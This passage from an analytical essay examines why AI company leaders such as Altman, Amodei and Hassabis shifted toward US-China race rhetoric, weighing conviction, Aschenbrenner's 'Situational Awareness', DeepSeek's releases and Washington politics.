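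Hassabis may have had a business reason to speak gently. AI laboratories compete for researchers, many of whom are Chinese. In 2025 Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and named Anthropic's statements about China as one of his reasons. But OpenAI and Anthropic also needed Chinese researchers, and Altman and Amodei still presented AI as a contest with autocracies.

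## How far convictions and changed circumstances explain the differences

Leaders may also have meant what they said, or changed their language because the situation changed. Long-held convictions explain fairly well why Amodei and Hassabis disagree, but not why anyone began to speak differently in 2024. DeepSeek's best-known models can't explain that change either, because they were released after Altman and Amodei had published their essays. The presidential election explains more, but mostly it explains what leaders said from January 2025 on.

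### Amodei and the people around him

Amodei warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Paul Triolo, a critic of the chip controls, quotes the warning in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. By July 2023 Amodei wanted the Senate to secure America's lead, so his main change of mind came between those dates. He may have changed only his view of how to respond to the danger, since he still said in 2025 that a race worried him.

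In those years, researchers worried about AI's dangers were developing the idea that governments could control AI by controlling chips. Triolo points to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that treated computing power as a key factor. One of its writers, Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei. According to Triolo, concern about anyone who might misuse AI narrowed to concern about China in 2021 and 2022.

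The idea reached the government through a small network. Open Philanthropy gave money to both the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND. The foundation's backer, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook and was an early funder of Anthropic. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces the key work on the 2022 export controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and became RAND's president in 2022. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

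Amodei credited a RAND draft for his entente strategy, which links him to this network. The link is some evidence that he was sincere, because people who sold no AI had reached similar conclusions. But shared funding doesn't prove shared opinions. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million and is the main funder of Transformer, where Liu attacked the race narrative.

### Shared science and openness

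Hassabis's words in 2024 fit a belief that science is a shared undertaking. He had wanted something like CERN for AI for years, and he obtained a promise against military use when he sold DeepMind in 2014, long before there was talk of an AI race. He still signed Google's post in February 2025, and he defended the decision by pointing to changed circumstances, saying that the world had become more dangerous.

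It is harder to believe that Zuckerberg was committed to openness, because his support for it weakened when Meta began to plan closed models. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote his August 2026 essay on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Publishing a model's weights can't slow a rival who is free to download them. Openness was at most one of Zuckerberg's aims, and he gave it less weight when it conflicted with others.

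A conviction that stays the same can explain why two people disagree, but not why one of them starts to talk differently. This objection applies only partly to Amodei. The Senate had asked him about AI's risks in 2023, whereas he chose his own subject in *Machines of Loving Grace*, so the essay may be his first long statement of a belief he already held.

### What does Altman believe?

Altman's statements in 2023 and after the change of president are only partly consistent with firm convictions about democracy and AI. At his first Senate hearing, in 2023, he proposed a federal agency to license and audit powerful models (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025, he told senators, "We need the space to innovate and to move quickly" (Tech Brew, 2025).

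Altman's political allies changed too. TechSpot's *Sam Altman steps into political power vacuum after Musk breaks with Trump* describes him as a consistent supporter of Democratic candidates who became a key adviser to Trump on AI. In 2026 OpenAI published an "industrial policy" plan with progressive-sounding proposals, and The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* interpreted it as an appeal to Democrats because they might win the midterm elections. That article is a hostile opinion piece, but Altman himself called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists" that September, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, and that label would also suit a company that has to work with both parties.

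Any company that needs permits and electricity must deal with whoever governs, so none of this proves that Altman is insincere. He has also kept some of his language. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* finds him presenting a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI in his appearances before Congress since 2024. But the meaning of "democratic" kept changing, and by May 2025 democratic AI had become something a foreign government could get from an American company. That month OpenAI offered to help other countries build data centres and, in the process, to "spread democratic AI". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI* quotes the company as saying that the best way to do this was "partnering closely with the US government".

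Altman has more consistently believed that extremely capable AI is coming and that OpenAI should help build it. That belief fits his 2017 pitch, the Beijing speech and the op-ed equally well, so it doesn't explain why he chose cooperation on one occasion and rivalry on another.

### "Situational Awareness"

Perhaps leaders changed their language because they came to think more was at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, made the fullest argument for higher stakes in 2024. OpenAI fired him that April, saying he had leaked internal information. He said he had only shared a safety document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really fired him over his memo about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

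In June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. Its argument about China runs as follows:

1. AI has improved predictably with more computing power and better methods. If the trend continues, AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".
2. AGI can then do AI research itself, and may produce superintelligence soon afterwards.
3. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be decisive in war.
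4. China can compete. It can build power plants faster than America, make adequate chips, and steal the best methods from poorly guarded laboratories.
5. In a close race neither side could afford to slow down for safety. With a two-year lead, America could delay by six months at a critical point.
6. America should therefore lock down its laboratories, build its data centres at home and work with its armed forces. Once it is clearly winning, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits, and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for accepting limits on dangerous AI.

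Aschenbrenner supported the third step with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. He estimated in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He thought superintelligence could bring decades of such technological progress in a few years.

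But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answered that superintelligent systems could find hidden submarines and build near-perfect missile defences. Rendall and his co-authors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods. They also question the sixth step, since China might attack before America's lead became decisive. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that the incentives for a first strike would initially be "tremendous", and he hoped a well-timed offer would prevent one.

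*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that Aschenbrenner's own assumptions count against a race. If superintelligence would give a country decisive military power, a rival has good reason to stop the leader by force, and both sides have reason to neglect safety. The winner could also use that power at home, against the democracy that the race was meant to protect. This objection is strong because rejecting Aschenbrenner's premise about decisive power also removes most of the reason to race.

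Kannegieter (2024), an early critic, disputed the timetable instead. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, he argued that language models could not reason, would run short of data and would keep inventing facts. The claim about reasoning has held up poorly, since he published it in August and OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, the next month. He also warned that leaders who expect a decisive contest within three years can justify almost anything to win it, and that warning has held up better.

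### How people received the essay

Fortune (2025) reported that investors and national security officials eagerly shared the essay and that Ivanka Trump praised it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, called it one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. He imagined a general reading it and saying, "This requires action."

Many safety researchers felt betrayed because they thought Aschenbrenner had turned their case for caution into a sales pitch, especially as he was starting an investment fund at the same time. Others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad that more people would hear them. Aaronson later worried that people who wanted to speed up AI regardless of the consequences would use the essay, whatever its author believed.

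The effect of Aschenbrenner's essay on company leaders is uncertain. Altman's op-ed appeared about seven weeks later, and Amodei's October essay set out a similar plan, in which democracies gain a lead and then offer their rivals a share of the benefits. In February 2025 Amodei used the same example as Aschenbrenner, of spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. Aschenbrenner also had connections at Anthropic. He had worked at a charitable fund with Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, and had been a roommate of Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher.

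But in 2023 Amodei had already asked for a lead that would give America "breathing room". An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had written up "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs", so he and Amodei probably drew on the same conversations. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Two months later, Katzke and Futerman still thought that the idea of racing to superintelligence had not significantly influenced American military and industrial policy.

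### Did the leaders think more was at stake?

Altman's record counts against this explanation. In 2023 OpenAI was already aiming to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, and Altman was asking for international oversight and Chinese help. So he already thought the stakes were enormous when he spoke of cooperation. A year later he published an op-ed about rivalry. If a new estimate of AI's power had changed his mind, that would have been his best argument, but the op-ed mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence.

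Higher stakes don't automatically lead to race rhetoric. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* distinguishes people who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world from people who expect superintelligence to escape human control. Both groups think it may come soon, and they disagree mainly about whether its owners could control it. Someone who shortens their forecast from twenty years to three may therefore become more eager either to win the race or to stop it.

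The explanation fits Amodei better. He expected powerful AI within a few years, and his October essay linked its arrival to the balance between democracies and autocracies. Hassabis's longer forecast of five to ten years may have made a race seem less urgent to him. The pattern does not hold among the defence companies. Wang doubted that AGI would come by 2027, and Karp cared more about weapons than about AGI, yet both spoke of a contest earlier than Amodei did.

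### DeepSeek as a test of timing

DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 and its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. Altman, Amodei and Clegg had published their main texts of 2024 before either release, so neither model can have caused them.

Some earlier Chinese progress could count:

- **GLM-4:** Zhipu, a Beijing company, released it in early 2024. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, say that it matched the best Western models.
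- **Yi-Large:** Aschenbrenner placed this model from the Chinese company 01.AI in the same class as GPT-4, but noted that it came more than a year after GPT-4.
- **Qwen:** Aschenbrenner saw signs that Alibaba's models also relied on Western open-source work.
- **Huawei's Ascend 910B chip:** Aschenbrenner estimated that it gave two to three times less performance for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip.

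There is little sign that these releases changed anyone's mind, though they could have worried a careful observer. Aschenbrenner, who wanted to raise the alarm, rated Chinese models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. Wang thought the best Chinese models were nearly copies of American ones. In his op-ed, Altman cited China's goal for 2030, which the State Council had set in 2017, but no Chinese model. Leaders could still have feared what China would do next, but they could have feared that in 2023 too.

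DeepSeek could have influenced what leaders said in 2025, though less than many people assume. Smith's call to "win the essential race", Amodei's article with Pottinger and OpenAI's blueprint all appeared in the first two weeks of January, after the release of V3 but before that of R1, which caused most of the alarm. Wang's advertisement ran the day after R1's release, but he had been writing about an AI war since 2022. DeepSeek more likely influenced OpenAI's March advice to the White House, which mentions it repeatedly.

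Officials also used R1 to defend a decision they had already made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out, and David Sacks said afterwards that the model had proved Trump right. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, conclude instead from R1 that moving faster can also help a rival advance. R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by only four months, and they argue that o1 had shown competitors which approach worked. This wouldn't apply to every technology, and they accept that the makers of the most advanced chipmaking machines have kept a lead for decades.

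### Speaking to Washington

Leaders may instead have chosen words that would suit whoever won the election. In July 2024, a message about beating China was safe either way, because Republicans wanted to be tough on China and Biden's officials were almost as concerned. Transformer cites reporting by Axios that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China.

However, Washington had been receptive to talk of a race with China for some time. The Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022, eight months before Altman spoke in Beijing, so Washington's mood alone can't explain why he waited until July 2024 to take up that language. By then, senators' early interest in licensing AI had produced no law, an election was near, and OpenAI wanted far more data centres. Altman's language fits what he needed from officials at each point better than it fits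 any event in China.

The evidence is clearer after November 2024. Between 3 and 21 January 2025, Smith began using race rhetoric, OpenAI dropped the op-ed's call for dialogue with China, and Wang left democracy out of his letter to Trump. Hassabis changed less completely, since he was again asking for international rules a week after signing Google's post.

Tech Brew found that by May 2025 even groups that campaign for AI safety tended to argue in terms of national security. Most of them had no contracts to win. They changed their language because they wanted officials to listen, and a company leader could do the same without abandoning a belief.

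Amodei also adjusted his message for Trump by dropping the offer to share benefits with rivals. But he had asked for chip controls under Biden, and he kept asking for them when Trump's officials preferred exports. According to Triolo, Jack Clark told a Washington forum in May 2025 that people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities and that it was not a threat, though it might become a closer competitor with unlimited computing power. A company that only wanted to frighten officials would have played up DeepSeek's abilities. But Clark's account also supported the case that the chip controls were working.

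Altman changed his position again in 2026. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill the next day that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, Axios reported. He wanted the government, not any one company, to hold the tools and decide when to use them. AI had become much more capable by then, so he may have changed his mind for good reasons. But he also spoke at a time when many employees of OpenAI and its competitors were saying the same thing.

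### Is China racing?

Leaders can't have been responding to a Chinese race for superintelligence if there wasn't one. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argues that Americans largely constructed this race. He and Loke accept that the two countries compete in AI. They deny that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first, and give several kinds of evidence:

- Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They regard current methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough.
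- The government's main aim is to spread AI through the economy, so that China depends less on cheap exports.
- A 2024 resolution drafted by Xi Jinping and other leaders proposed a system to oversee AI security.
- There is no sign of a huge state investment in AGI like the Manhattan Project.

Liu also notes that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese term for AGI, Liu adds, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a machine that surpasses people. China promised in its five-year plan of March 2026 to "explore development paths" for AGI, but Liu takes the cautious wording as a sign that the government had not committed itself.

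The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. The three companies invest much less than their American competitors, but DeepSeek's models came close to the best American ones.

China's lack of a state project is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States had none in 2024 either. Private companies were paying for the American data centres, and a congressional commission only recommended a government programme that November. If American companies' ambitions count as racing, Chinese companies' ambitions should too. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could answer that American companies are mainly racing one another and use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

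Aschenbrenner based his position on what he expected Beijing to do later, rather than on what it wanted at the time. He agreed that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to "wake up" to AGI, but predicted that it would make an extraordinary effort once it did. He compared China with Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared but was competing seriously a year and a half later. China's present plans can neither refute nor support this prediction, which would justify the same policy whatever China did.

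Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the superpowers are in one race and companies in another. He sees little sign of an arms control agreement. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing even if AGI is near, and doubt that an advantage would last when rivals can steal the methods. Rendall and his co-authors cite their paper when noting that AI development still lacks the secrecy and tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

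Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, calls it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes that China is now trying to develop such AI first, and fears that American talk of a race will persuade it to try.

A little direct evidence supports that fear. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that America is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the group that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy, the war historian Lawrence Freedman shows how pressures at home can lock states into such competitions as firmly as real threats can.

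### Which explanation fits each leader

- **Altman** mostly adapted to his audience and to OpenAI's need for computing power. Private messages from early 2024 showing that new information about China had alarmed him would change this. So would a costly choice, such as turning down a profitable data centre in an autocracy.
- **Amodei** is best explained by conviction, because he asked for much the same policy under two presidents and at some cost. If Anthropic gave up chip controls in return for a better supply of chips, or if internal papers showed that it first wanted them to hold back competitors, commercial interest would explain more.
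- **Hassabis** spoke from conviction in 2024, but circumstances and Google's interests explain the post of February 2025 better. His earlier restraint would mean less if Google had told him to avoid the subject of China.
- **Zuckerberg** followed Meta's commercial interest most closely. He could show that openness matters more to him by publishing Meta's best models even when it could charge for them.
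- **Smith** adapted to the new administration. The G42 deal shows that Microsoft already had the policy, so the best counter-evidence would be a memo from before the election that described it as a race with China.
- **Suleyman** had published his views on containment before he joined Microsoft, which favours conviction. But the evidence about China comes mainly from one interview, and a tougher speech to another audience that year would weaken it.
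- **Wang** had both personal and commercial reasons to talk about an AI war, and they pointed the same way. His time at Meta could help to separate them. If he loses interest in the subject now that he no longer runs a Pentagon supplier, sales probably mattered more than he said.
- **Karp** has argued for years that engineers should help the armed forces, and he kept to this while changing his party allegiance. Conviction and Palantir's business are hard to tell apart here too, unless he tried to keep competitors out of the military work he calls a duty.
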